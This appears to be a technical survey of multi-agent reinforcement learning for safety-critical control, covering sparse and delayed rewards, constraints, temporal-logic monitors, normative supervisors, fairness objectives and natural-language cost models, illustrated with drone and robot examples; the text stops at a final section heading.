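# Multi-agent reinforcement learning for safety-critical control with sparse or delayed rewards: training, checking and deployment

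## Background: learned teams, late rewards and safety

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several decision-makers, called agents, by trial and reward in a shared environment. The agents may be drones searching an area, vehicles crossing a junction, or controllers that each run one part of a power grid. Engineers define a score rather than specifying what each agent should do in each situation, and an algorithm adjusts the agents' behaviour to raise that score, often over millions of simulated steps.

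The best-known successes of multi-agent reinforcement learning are in games, where losing a match does no harm and a simulator can replay it repeatedly. With physical equipment, some outcomes must not happen even once. The reward may also come late or rarely, or represent a rule of conduct that no sensor measures.

### Reinforcement learning with one agent

At each step $t$ an agent finds its environment in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a number, the reward $r_t$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule by which it chooses: for each state, a probability for each action. An episode is one run from start to finish. Its return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards usually weighted down by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

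$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under the policy $\pi$. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines ordinary reinforcement learning as seeking only the policy with the highest expected return.

A close relative of the value function, $Q(s,a)$, is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Q-learning, the classic algorithm, corrects its estimate of $Q$ after every step. It computes a target $y$, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action $b$, and moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ (the learning rate) of the way towards it:

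$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s', b), \qquad Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,y.$$

Suppose the current estimate is 2, the step gives no reward, and the best estimate in the next state is 5. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is 4.95 and the estimate rises to $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 4.95 = 2.295$. In this basic form, a reward first changes only the estimate for the step just before it, then on a later visit the estimate for the step before that, so a reward at step 200 affects the estimates for the opening moves only after many repetitions. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without a table of estimates, by making an action more likely when the return after it was better than expected.

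### A team of drones on a grid

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) describes a small simulated task in which a team of 3, 5 or 7 identical drones has 200 steps to capture three stationary targets on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves up, down, left or right. It senses targets only within 2 cells, at most 25 of the 400 cells at a time, and can send one of 128 message symbols to teammates up to 8 cells away. The rewards are +10 for each target, +100 for capturing all three, −1 for each collision and −0.01 for each step.

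If rewards are added into one undiscounted team score, a mission completed without collisions at step 120 scores 30 + 100 − 1.2 = 128.8. A team that finds two targets, collides three times and runs out of time scores 20 − 3 − 2 = 15.

The movement rules are simple, but the number of possible joint actions grows quickly. Five drones with five actions each have $5^5 = 3{,}125$ joint actions per step; seven drones have 78,125. Over a full episode, five drones make 1,000 individual choices, which allows $5^{1000}$ possible sequences, roughly 1 followed by 699 zeros. *Scaling up multi-agent reinforcement learning for large agent teams and long-horizon tasks* (Geng, Pateria and colleagues, 2026) treats the number of agents and the length of the task as the two dimensions of scale in MARL, and the number of possible sequences in the drone task grows exponentially with both. If the designers gave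 only the final +100 reward, it would be the only training signal for up to 1,000 choices, including those that wasted time.

Farooq and Iqbal note that a gridworld is simpler than continuous motion. A team's performance in a gridworld simulation is not evidence about aircraft.

### Partial views and a shared reward

The standard model of a cooperating team in which each agent sees only part of the state and all share one reward is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a tuple, that is, an ordered list, of nine components. The drone task supplies all nine, with messages as an addition:

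| Symbol | Meaning | In the drone task |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbb{I}$ | the agents | 3, 5 or 7 drones |
| $\mathbb{S}$ | the true states | positions, velocities, targets captured so far |
| $\mathbb{A}_i$ | actions of agent $i$ | stay, up, down, left, right |
| $T$ | probability of each next state | fixed movement rules on the grid |
| $R$ | reward for a state and a joint action | +10, +100, −1, −0.01 |
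| $\mathbb{O}_i$ | what agent $i$ can observe | 14 numbers, plus incoming messages |
| $O$ | probability of each observation | targets visible only within 2 cells |
| $\mathcal{H}$ | horizon, the number of steps | 200 |
| $\gamma$ | discount factor | a choice of the designer |

No drone sees the whole state, so each drone's local policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ depends on its history $h_i$, the record of its own actions and observations so far. A drone that forgets where it has looked may search the same corner twice. Amato warns that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory.

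Memory greatly increases the number of policies to search. Suppose two agents each have two actions and two possible observations. In a task of three steps, an agent can face 7 different observation histories, so it has $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies, and the pair has 16,384. A fourth step raises the number of histories to 15 and the number of joint policies to over a billion. Finding an exact solution takes essentially doubly exponential effort in the worst case, so practical methods look for good policies without guaranteeing that they are the best.

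### Why the ground moves under each learner

The simplest approach is for each drone to run Q-learning on its own and treat its teammates as part of the environment. This would be sound if the teammates' policies were fixed, but they change as the teammates learn.

Suppose a drone can move into a cell beside a target, where the progress is worth 0.5 and a collision costs 1. Early in training, a teammate enters the same cell one time in ten, so the move is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 on average. Later, the teammate has also discovered the target and enters the cell six times in ten, so the same move is worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The right action has changed even though the grid, targets and rewards have not. This is called non-stationarity. The environment appears to each agent to shift because the other agents' changing policies are part of it.

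Independent Q-learning may for this reason never settle, and stored experience can make this worse. Amato recounts that early deep-learning versions did better with their memory of past episodes switched off, because agents that each drew a different sample from memory were no longer learning from the same events. Policy-gradient learners that update together on the same episodes converge, but only to a local optimum, and Amato knows of no MARL algorithm that guarantees the global optimum under partial observation.

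Agents with accurate individual value estimates can still fail to coordinate. Suppose two drones meet head-on and will pass safely if both swerve left or both swerve right. Each drone's own values for left and right are then equal, so one drone may choose left and the other right.

### Training together, acting apart

The usual answer to both problems is centralised training with decentralised execution: the algorithm uses team-wide information in training, but each deployed agent acts on its own observations. A simulator knows where every drone is and what every drone just did, so the training algorithm may as well use it. In the drone task the deployed agents' observations include the messages they receive. (Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, would call such a team "distributed" and keep "decentralised" for agents that do not communicate,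 but they concede that the field has no agreed usage.)

Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the dominant paradigm for cooperative teams. They also note that the methods typically assume a fixed set of agents and often perform poorly when the team's composition, or what its members can observe, changes in deployment. In a drone fleet, one failed battery is enough to cause such a change.

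MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) is a policy-gradient method of this kind. Each agent has a policy network that reads local information, and training adds a second network, the critic, which estimates the expected return. Training makes actions more likely when they did better than the critic's estimate, and it limits how far a single update can move the policy. Only training needs the critic, so the critic can use the global state. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) found in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* that this simple method matched or beat QMIX on most of their StarCraft battle maps. That result is now old and concerns games, but researchers still use the method. Farooq and Iqbal, for example, train their drones with a version of MAPPO that has memory.

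QMIX is a value-based method. Each agent learns its own $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, and a mixing network combines these into one team value $Q_{tot}$, which training fits to the shared reward. The combination must satisfy $\partial Q_{tot} / \partial Q_i \geq 0$ for every agent, so that the team value never falls when an individual value rises. *QMIX* (2018) achieves this with non-negative mixing weights, which auxiliary networks compute from the full state. When every agent picks its own best action, the result is also the best joint action according to $Q_{tot}$, so the deployed team does not need the mixing network. However, a monotonic mixture cannot represent a preference that reverses with a teammate's simultaneous choice. For example, when two drones meet head-on, left is better than right for one only if the other also goes left.

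### Rewards that are rare, late or about norms

Neither algorithm has a special remedy for a bad reward signal, and the literature often treats bad signals as one problem. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) covers delayed and sparse rewards under a single heading and illustrates them with the length of play, about 20,000 decisions in a match of the video game *Dota 2* compared with 150 in a game of Go. Length matters, but focusing on it obscures the differences between problems that need different treatment.

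A **sparse reward** is zero at almost every step, so the difficulty is finding it at all. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *MIR*, observe that joint action sequences that lead to reward become exponentially rarer as the exploration space grows. If five drones must each pick one particular action out of five at the same moment, random play succeeds on average once in 3,125 attempts. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a team reward of this type, which stays at zero until every agent has finished its task, even if four out of five have succeeded.

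A **delayed reward** arrives long after the actions that earned it, often only at the end of the episode. The team may collect the reward regularly and still not learn which actions to repeat. Discounting makes this harder. At the first step of a 200-step episode, a final reward of +100 counts for about 13.5 if $\gamma$ is 0.99, and for less than 0.004 if $\gamma$ is 0.95. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) defines a formal measure of the delay, the credit assignment length, which is roughly the smallest number of steps after which the best action has collected more reward than any alternative.

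Sparse and delayed rewards can occur separately. A controller that earns a point the moment it shuts down a pump during a rare fault has a sparse reward with no delay. A reservoir controller scored every hour on the downstream water level, which depends on how much water it released twelve hours earlier, has a delayed reward that is not sparse. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the two as separate issues. A single reward at the end of an episode is both sparse and delayed, and in a team that one outcome must guide many agents' earlier actions (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Credit assignment means finding out which agent's action, at which step, produced the outcome.

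The drone task gives a penalty of 0.01 at every step, so its reward is not strictly sparse. But until the mission ends, the penalty is the same whatever the drones do, so it gives them no information about where to fly.

A **normatively loaded reward** represents a rule about what ought to be done, such as a rule about fairness, priority or duty of care. Such a reward can be wrong even when it is frequent and prompt. For example, a traffic controller might lose a point for every second that any vehicle waits. A signal plan that saves sixty drivers on the main road 5 seconds each, but makes one driver on a side road wait 240 seconds longer, then gains 60 points. Whether the plan is acceptable is a question of fairness that cannot be settled by further training. Norm-conforming learning is a separate line of research that includes *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026).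 This research draws on the logic of obligation, including the difficult question of what an agent ought to do after it has broken a rule.

### What makes control safety-critical

In the drone task, the penalty for a collision is a tenth of the reward for a target. An operator of real drones would probably reject that trade-off and insist that the drones must not collide. Control is safety-critical when some failures do irreversible harm. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm's torque limit. Exceeding it even once can permanently damage the hardware, so a good average over many runs is not enough.

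Such failures are also rare in a reasonably competent system, so the team has few examples to learn from. If a trained team collides in one mission out of 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that another 1,000 training episodes will contain no collision, in which case the penalty has no effect on the policy.

Reinforcement learning agents ordinarily learn what to avoid by failing. A simulated drone can crash thousands of times before it flies competently, but real equipment rarely allows this. For autonomous vehicles, Kushwaha and colleagues describe constraints intended to prevent any collision, even during learning. Teams of agents therefore make most of their mistakes in simulation, and every difference between the simulator and the real system is a possible safety problem.

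Safety requirements are harder to check when there are several agents. In their survey, Garg and colleagues define a safety property as "something bad never happens" and a liveness property as something good eventually happening, such as each robot reaching its goal. They separate safety properties that one agent can check on its own, like staying clear of a wall, from those that concern the whole team. Avoiding collisions between agents concerns the whole team. Five drones form 10 pairs to check and seven form 21, and a drone that is safe beside one teammate may be unsafe beside another. According to the survey, MARL without explicit constraints has no safety guarantee, in theory or in practice.

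### The order of work

Much of the engineering therefore lies outside the learning algorithm. Someone must first decide what goes into the reward, what becomes a constraint (a limit the policy must respect however much reward a violation would bring) and what stays a norm for people to judge. Engineers then have to get the policy to learn at all from rare or late rewards and, after that, keep it within its limits. Because a trained policy can still propose a dangerous action, they add a component that blocks such actions while the team runs. Where live experiments are too risky, they learn from logs of how an earlier controller behaved.

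After training and before deployment, the developers have to convince other people that the team can be trusted. Engineers search for failures, produce explanations that an operator can check, and try to prove properties of the team's policies when the model is small enough. Farooq and Iqbal take the drone task as far as this stage, using decision trees that imitate the trained networks.

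## Deciding what is a reward, what is a constraint and what is a norm

An engineer who wants the drones not to collide has to express this in a form a training algorithm can use. The drone task uses a penalty of 1 point. The engineer could also cap the average number of collisions, set a condition that must hold at every step, or add a rule that ranks above finding targets. Teams trained under these different versions can behave very differently.

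| Form | The collision rule in that form |
|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Subtract 1 point for each collision |
| Limit on expected cost | On average, at most 0.01 collisions per mission |
| Limit in every state | No two drones share a cell at any step |
| Chance constraint | At least 99% of missions pass without a collision |
| Temporal-logic formula | After a near miss, neither drone moves until the operator clears it |
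| Strict priority | Among the policies with the fewest collisions, choose the one that finds the most targets |

### A penalty sets a price

A penalty promises only that collisions count for something, and how much they count depends on the rest of the reward. Suppose two drones can reach the last target sooner by cutting through the same cell, and the shortcut makes a collision certain. The collision costs 1 point and finishing the mission brings 100. If the shortcut raises the probability of finishing by $\Delta$, then, ignoring discounting, the team's average gain is

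$$100\,\Delta - 1.$$

Accepting a collision increases expected return whenever it raises the chance of finishing by more than one percentage point ($\Delta > 0.01$). A shortcut that raises that chance from 90% to 92% adds a net one point of expected return, so a well-trained team will take it and crash.

With a larger penalty, a collision must bring a larger gain to be worthwhile, but the agent can still trade safety for reward. At −50, a move certain to cause a collision is worthwhile only if it adds more than 50 percentage points. Most dangerous moves carry only a risk of collision, though. A close pass with a 2% risk loses 1 point on average at that penalty, so it is worthwhile if it adds more than one percentage point.

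Very large penalties also make learning harder. A team that never moves scores −2 over 200 steps, while a team early in training that collides ten times at −50 each loses 500 points, so the easiest way to improve is to stop flying. Whatever the penalty, the designer learns the collision rate only after training.

### Limits on the average, on every state and on the mission

A constrained Markov game separates the task from the limit. In the version that Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, use for cooperating teams, a cost function $C$ sits beside the team reward $R$, and the designer sets a budget $d$:

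$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t C(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the joint action. The designer no longer has to guess how large the penalty for a collision should be. Many training methods still penalise the cost by maximising $J_r - \lambda J_c$, but the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ until the cost fits the budget.

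A constraint on expected cost limits only the average. A budget of 0.01 collisions per mission allows one collision in every hundred missions, or ten collisions in one mission out of a thousand. Discounting loosens the constraint further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 150 counts for 0.22, so four collisions at that step count for less than one at the start. A team-wide budget also allows one drone to use all of it. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) appears to give each agent its own cost limits partly for this reason, and its algorithm, MACPO, at least estimates costs separately for each agent.

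If costs can't be negative, a budget of zero rules out violations, because the average can be zero only if every cost is zero. But training may not meet that budget. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), the method CA-MAMBA had a limit of zero on one StarCraft map but ended with an average cost of 4.23, while winning 82% of its games. MACPO has theoretical bounds on cost, but *SafeDiSTL* (2026) notes that sampling error and local approximations prevent practical updates from guaranteeing the constraint on every trajectory.

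A limit in every state requires $s_t \in S_{safe}$ at every step of every run. Operators usually have this form in mind, and it is the strictest, but there may be no policy that can satisfy it. A drone flying at full speed towards a wall one metre away is still in a permitted state, but it may have no action that avoids a collision. If gusts of wind have no upper bound, no policy can guarantee that the drone stays clear of the wall. The designer must then either assume a maximum gust or accept some probability of failure.

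A chance constraint states that probability. In its joint form it covers the whole mission of $N$ steps:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N \in S_{safe}) \ge \alpha.$$

A safety limit per step is much weaker than the same limit per mission. If each of 200 steps is safe with probability 99%, independently of the others, only 13% of missions finish safely. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) describes the traditional workaround, which uses Boole's inequality to bound the mission risk by the sum of the step risks. To keep the mission risk at 1%, a designer can therefore allow each of the 200 steps a risk of 0.005%. This is safe but can be far too strict when violations tend to occur in the same missions. Limiting the risk of the mission as a whole avoids this excess strictness, but the best action may then depend on what has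 already happened as well as on the current state.

A chance constraint also doesn't specify what happens in the runs that are allowed to fail. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a controller can either wait, which has zero cost and always fails, or go, which has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required success rate is 25%, the policy with the lowest expected cost is to choose between waiting and going by tossing a fair coin. The controller therefore takes the action that always fails in about half the runs, because doing so lowers the expected cost.

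Schmid and colleagues found the same behaviour in a simulated delivery robot that had to reach its target safely in 60% of runs. On a map with a narrow slit between obstacles, the conventional policy's successful runs had an average cost of 16.23, while its failed runs averaged 0.68 because the robot barely left its starting point. The researchers then counted only the cost of successful runs, so giving up no longer lowered the measured cost. The average cost of successful runs fell to 14.31, and most failures were now accidents on risky routes. Their formulation seems better wherever failure is irreversible, since the fuel saved is irrelevant if an aircraft crashes.

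### Formulas and monitor automata

Some requirements concern the order of events, which a cost attached to single states cannot express. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of steps using labels that are true or false at each step. The part of LTL that engineers use for safety needs three operators besides "and", "or" and negated labels:

- $\bigcirc\varphi$ (next): $\varphi$ holds at the next step.
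- $\varphi \,\mathcal{W}\, \psi$ (weak until): $\varphi$ holds at every step before $\psi$ first holds, or forever if $\psi$ never does.
- $\square\varphi$ (always): $\varphi$ holds at this step and every later one.

Any run that breaks such a formula does so at a definite step, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. Take the rule that a drone with a low-battery warning must not engage a target until it has recharged:

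$$\square\big(low \rightarrow \bigcirc(\neg engage \;\mathcal{W}\; charged)\big)$$

The ordinary "until" would also require the drone to recharge eventually, and no one could confirm from a finite log that it never will. The weak "until" lets a drone land and stay on the ground without recharging.

A standard algorithm translates a formula of this kind into a monitor automaton, a small machine that reads the labels at each step and changes state. Three states are enough here (assuming that *low* and *charged* never hold together):

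| Step | Labels that hold | Monitor state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *engage* | free |
| 2 | *low* | restricted |
| 3 | none | restricted |
| 4 | *charged* | free |
| 5 | *low*, *engage* | restricted |
| 6 | *engage* | violated, permanently |

Step 5 is legal because the duty begins at the step after the warning. If the designers intended something else, they can see the mistake in the table before training starts.

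The policy needs the monitor's state as an input, since the right action at a given grid position can change after a warning. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, add the automaton states to the agent's state for this purpose. They let their formulas refer to actions as well as states, because norms often forbid an act regardless of its result. Adding monitor states enlarges the state space. Five drones with one three-state monitor each have $3^5 = 243$ combinations of monitor states, and a second such monitor per drone raises the number to 59,049.

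Shields start from a formula because it has a precise meaning and can be checked mechanically at every step. Someone must still define its labels, such as which voltage counts as *low*, and a rule about two drones may depend on a label that neither drone can observe alone. A plain LTL formula also cannot specify an acceptable probability of failure, but PCTL, a related logic, can.

### Turning a formula into a reward

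A formula is either satisfied or not, so the obvious reward for it is a single one at the end of the run. Such a reward is sparse and delayed, which makes learning slow or unstable. Schmid and colleagues had this problem when they trained their robot by reinforcement learning. The robot received a reward of $\lambda$ at the last step if it had safely reached the target, and nothing otherwise.

Their remedy is a form of lexicographic training, which deals with objectives in order of importance. They first set $\lambda$ high and start the robot at random places on the map, some of them close enough to the target for it to succeed by luck. Training then continues from the real starting point, until the robot usually succeeds more often than required. Only after that do they adjust $\lambda$, after each episode, in proportion to the difference between the measured success rate and the target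 $\alpha$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \eta\,(\text{measured success rate} - \alpha).$$

While the robot is safer than it needs to be, $\lambda$ falls and saving energy matters more. Training took between 91 and 132 minutes per map. Dynamic programming, which computes values over a grid of all states, took 80 to 110 seconds for one value of $\lambda$, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The learned policy was worse than dynamic programming on three of the four maps. On the map with the slit, it never found the shortcut, and its successful runs used more energy (16.30 against 14.31), perhaps because training that begins with the safest behaviour tends to stay near it. These results are for one simulated robot. A team would face the same sparse reward with many more joint actions to search.

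A reward machine is an automaton that gives a reward when it changes state, so it can split a single final reward into stages. Suppose drone A must fetch a battery and use it to power a gate, drone B must then collect a sample behind the gate, and both must meet at the base. The team's machine changes state after each of these four subtasks. Instead of giving 100 points for the meeting, it can give 10, 20, 30 and 40 points for the subtasks in turn, so the team gets its first signal after one subtask instead of four.

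For a team, the designer can also split the machine into one local machine per drone. Drone A's keeps the events battery, gate and meeting, and drone B's keeps gate, sample and meeting. Each drone then learns a shorter task, and the drones synchronise on the events they share. The split is sound only if the local machines, run side by side, accept the same sequences of events as the original. If B's machine omitted the gate, B could treat the sample as its first stage and fly at a closed gate.

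Staged rewards can also distort the task. If dropping the battery resets the machine by one stage, drone A can pick up and drop the battery forever, earning 10 points each time, unless the machine rewards each stage only once.

Rewarding agents for obeying a rule has a similar weakness. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan tested it on a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore to sell at a market, under a rule against taking wood. A conditional rule holds trivially whenever its condition is false, so the merchant earned the compliance reward at almost every step and learned to prolong its journey. In their smallest example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the compliance reward had to exceed 103.1 to stop the merchant taking wood and stay below 60.0 to stop it loitering in a bandits' area, so no value could do both. They instead wrote formulas for violations and attached a penalty to each, so that an agent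 gains nothing from a rule that does not currently apply.

### Strict priority

A strict priority order, also called a lexicographic order, removes the exchange rate between objectives, so no number of targets reached can make up for a collision. The agent keeps a separate value estimate for each objective. At each step it finds the actions with the best safety value and, among those, picks the one with the best task value.

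That promise can be too strong. Suppose hovering has an expected 0 collisions and a task value of 40, while flying on has an expected 0.001 collisions and a task value of 90. Under strict priority the drone hovers, and it would still hover if the risk of flying on were one in a billion. Learned estimates make this worse, because two equally safe actions will rarely have exactly equal estimates, so the task value will rarely affect the choice. The usual fix is to treat all actions up to some risk threshold as equally safe. With a threshold of 0.002 expected collisions, the drone flies on. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, but an operator can more easily answer "how much risk is acceptable?" than "how many points is a collision worth?"

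### Duties that begin with a breach

A constraint marks behaviour that should not occur. Norms also cover what should happen after someone breaks one. For example, one norm might require drones to stay out of the airspace around a hospital helipad, and a second might require a drone that has entered anyway to leave at once and alert the operator. Logicians call the second norm a contrary-to-duty obligation.

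A hard limit on entering a forbidden zone is no help once the drone is inside, because the run has already failed. A single penalty of −10 for entering does little better, since a drone that leaves after 3 steps and one that stays for 20 and alerts nobody both lose 10 points. If the designer adds −1 for each further step inside and −5 for failing to send an alert, the first drone scores −13 and the second −35. To set these penalties, the designer has to foresee each breach and decide how bad the different ways of acting after it would be.

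Normative supervisors use a theorem prover for part of this reasoning. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, uses defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations in which a rule normally holds but an exception can override it. This suits traffic rules. For example, a car must not proceed at a red light, but it may turn right if that is safe. Further rules establish that turning right counts as proceeding and that coming within a metre of another object counts as unsafe.

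The supervisor runs inside a trained agent's control loop. At each step it translates the situation into facts, uses the prover to derive which actions the norms forbid, and passes the remaining actions to the policy. If every action is forbidden, it scores each by the number of norms applied minus the number defeated and selects the least bad. Engineers can change the rules without retraining the policy, and can use the prover's derivation to explain each decision.

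Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, moved the prover into training, where the agent receives a fixed penalty whenever the prover can derive that the chosen action is forbidden. This scheme handles contrary-to-duty obligations poorly. Suppose the helipad drone has three possible actions: turn away, leave and report, or carry on. It can take only one at a time, so the duty to turn away forbids the other two. Both earn the same penalty, and the agent has no reason to prefer reporting to carrying on. Neufeld suggests graded penalties. Later work with Ciabattoni and Tulcan takes a step in that direction by penalizing violations separately, and its case studies include contrary-to-duty obligations. The three also judge the earlier method computationally demanding, since the prover runs at every step of training.

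### A weight that makes compliance optimal

If norms do go into the reward as penalties, the obvious worry is that a large enough gain will always outweigh them. Rodriguez-Soto and co-authors showed that, in a finite problem, a sufficiently large weight prevents this. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) sets out their construction. The environment starts with separate rewards for the agent's own objective, $R_0$, and for ethical conduct, which has one part for norms, $R_N$, and one for praiseworthy acts, $R_E$. An "ethical embedding" merges them into

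$$R_0 + w_e\,(R_N + R_E)$$

with $w_e$ large enough that every optimal policy for the sum also has the best attainable ethical value.

A choice among three drone policies shows why such a weight exists and how large it may need to be. The right-hand columns give the mission score minus $w$ times the expected number of collisions.

| Policy | Mission score | Expected collisions | $w=1$ | $w=50$ | $w=200$ |
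|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 90 | 0.5 | **89.5** | 65 | −10 |
| Careful | 88 | 0.1 | 87.9 | **83** | 68 |
| Separate lanes | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 | **70** |

The careful policy earns 18 points more than the separate-lanes policy but causes 0.1 more collisions, so the collision-free separate-lanes policy scores higher only when the collision weight $w$ exceeds 18 / 0.1 = 180. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so this ratio has a maximum, and any weight above it is large enough. In a team, the ratio also depends on how the teammates behave, so a weight that works with one set of teammates may fail with another.

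The guarantee applies to the optimal policy, which learning rarely finds exactly. At $w = 200$, the careful policy is within 3% of the best score and still averages one collision every ten missions. Also, if every policy collides sometimes, the theorem guarantees only the lowest attainable average number of collisions, which may still be too high.

Weighted sums can also rule out reasonable compromises. A fourth policy that scored 75 with 0.05 collisions would be a reasonable compromise between careful flying and separate lanes, but it would not win at any weight. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) explains that trying different weights recovers only policies on the outer edge, or convex hull, of the achievable averages.

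Neufeld compared the weighted sum with strict priority in a miniature Pac-Man game on a 5-by-3 grid, where eating a ghost earned 200 points but broke a norm. The agents trained for 9,000 games and played 1,000 test games.

| Training | Supervisor in test games | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | no | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Weighted sum | no | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Strict priority | no | 82.0% | 0.142 |
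| Score only | yes | 46.6% | 0 |
| Weighted sum or strict priority | yes | 86.3% | 0.001 |

The weighted sum and strict priority led to the same policy, under which the agent still ate a ghost about once every seven games. Adding a supervisor stopped the violations, but an agent that had never trained with the norm then performed much worse, because it kept heading into situations where the supervisor blocked its preferred action. Training with the norm and supervising afterwards worked best. This combination makes sense for real controllers too, although results from a single agent in a 15-cell maze are weak evidence about them.

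### Fairness between agents

A shared team reward does not specify how the benefits are divided among the agents. To state a fairness objective, the designer needs a separate return for each agent. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) gives each player its own reward to maximise, under a shared limit on cost. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that many multi-agent examples are about distributing resources equitably, usually framed as maximising the benefit to the group.

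"Group benefit" is ambiguous. Suppose drones A and B belong to two delivery firms and share a landing pad. Three policies for the pad give these daily deliveries:

| Policy | A | B | Sum | Minimum | Nash welfare (product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A goes first | 20 | 2 | **22** | 2 | 40 |
| Weighted turns | 12 | 8 | 20 | 8 | **96** |
| Equal outcomes | 9 | 9 | 18 | **9** | 81 |

Maximizing the sum of the returns takes no account of how they are distributed. If the minimum is maximized instead, any loss of A's business is acceptable as long as it helps the worst-off drone a little. Nash welfare, the product of the returns, lies between the two, because doubling B's return offsets halving A's.

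The choice of units also affects the objectives differently. If each of B's deliveries consists of two parcels and the designer counts B's parcels, B's column doubles to 4, 16 and 18. Weighted turns then becomes the best policy by both the sum and the minimum. It was already the best by Nash welfare and remains so, because multiplying one agent's returns by a constant multiplies every product by that constant. One weakness of Nash welfare is that if B makes no deliveries under two policies, both products are zero, however much A's deliveries differ.

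The designer's harder decision is whether fairness should hold on average or within each episode. A policy that gives A all 18 landings one day and B all 18 the next looks fair because each firm averages 9 a day, but each day one firm gets nothing. The 2026 work on per-episode distributions shows that we cannot distinguish these two objectives using average returns and average violations, so evaluators have to examine individual episodes. Training is also difficult because the minimum or product of the two totals does not break down into per-step rewards, which the basic Q-learning update requires.

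### Rules in plain language

Writing a cost function or a formula takes expertise, and rules like "keep left unless overtaking" change between jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues therefore built SMALL (Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with natural Language constraints), which derives the cost from a sentence. A language model first condenses the rule. A text encoder, which they fine-tuned to place similar rules close together, converts the rule and a text description of what each agent observes into vectors. A second language model answers whether agent $i$ is breaking the rule, giving a flag $v^i_t$ of 0 or 1. The predicted cost is

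$$\hat{c}^{\,i}_t = v^i_t \cdot \max(0,\ \text{similarity score of rule and observation}),$$

and the team trains on reward minus $\lambda$ times this cost, using MAPPO or its relative HAPPO, which updates the agents one after another.

They tested SMALL on their own benchmark, LaMaSafe. It has a grid world with lava, water and grass; a set of tasks in which simulated robots must reach goals without touching hazards; and a highway on which five learning vehicles share the road with five others under four rules from the UK Highway Code. The table gives averages over three training runs for two four-legged "ant" robots on the easy layout:

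| Method | Reward | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPO | 12.5 ± 2.4 | 22.4 ± 4.0 |
| SMALL with HAPPO | 11.6 ± 2.1 | 5.8 ± 4.2 |
| The same with random vectors in place of the rule | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 34.5 ± 5.8 |
| The same without the yes-or-no flag | 5.1 ± 1.5 | 4.8 ± 1.1 |

SMALL cut violations by about three quarters and reward by 7%. The random vectors show that the content of the rule matters. On the highway, violations fell with each of the four rules, and rewards were 10–15% lower in some cases.

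This comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because plain HAPPO received the rule as an extra input but had no incentive to follow it. A better test is to compare it with methods that train on the true cost. In a 2024 preprint, Wang and colleagues found that SMALL usually performed about as well as such methods or slightly worse. Where SMALL earned more reward, they suspected that its cost model had wrongly accepted risky moves near hazards.

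Wang and colleagues state that SMALL gives no formal safety guarantee, and a cost of 5.8 still means several violations per episode. They suggest adding shields or barrier functions. If the hand-written program that turns observations into text or the language model that judges violations makes a mistake, the team learns to obey a misreading of the rule. A rule is easier to write in plain language than as a formula, but it is harder to inspect the meaning the team trains on.

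### The choice inside the number

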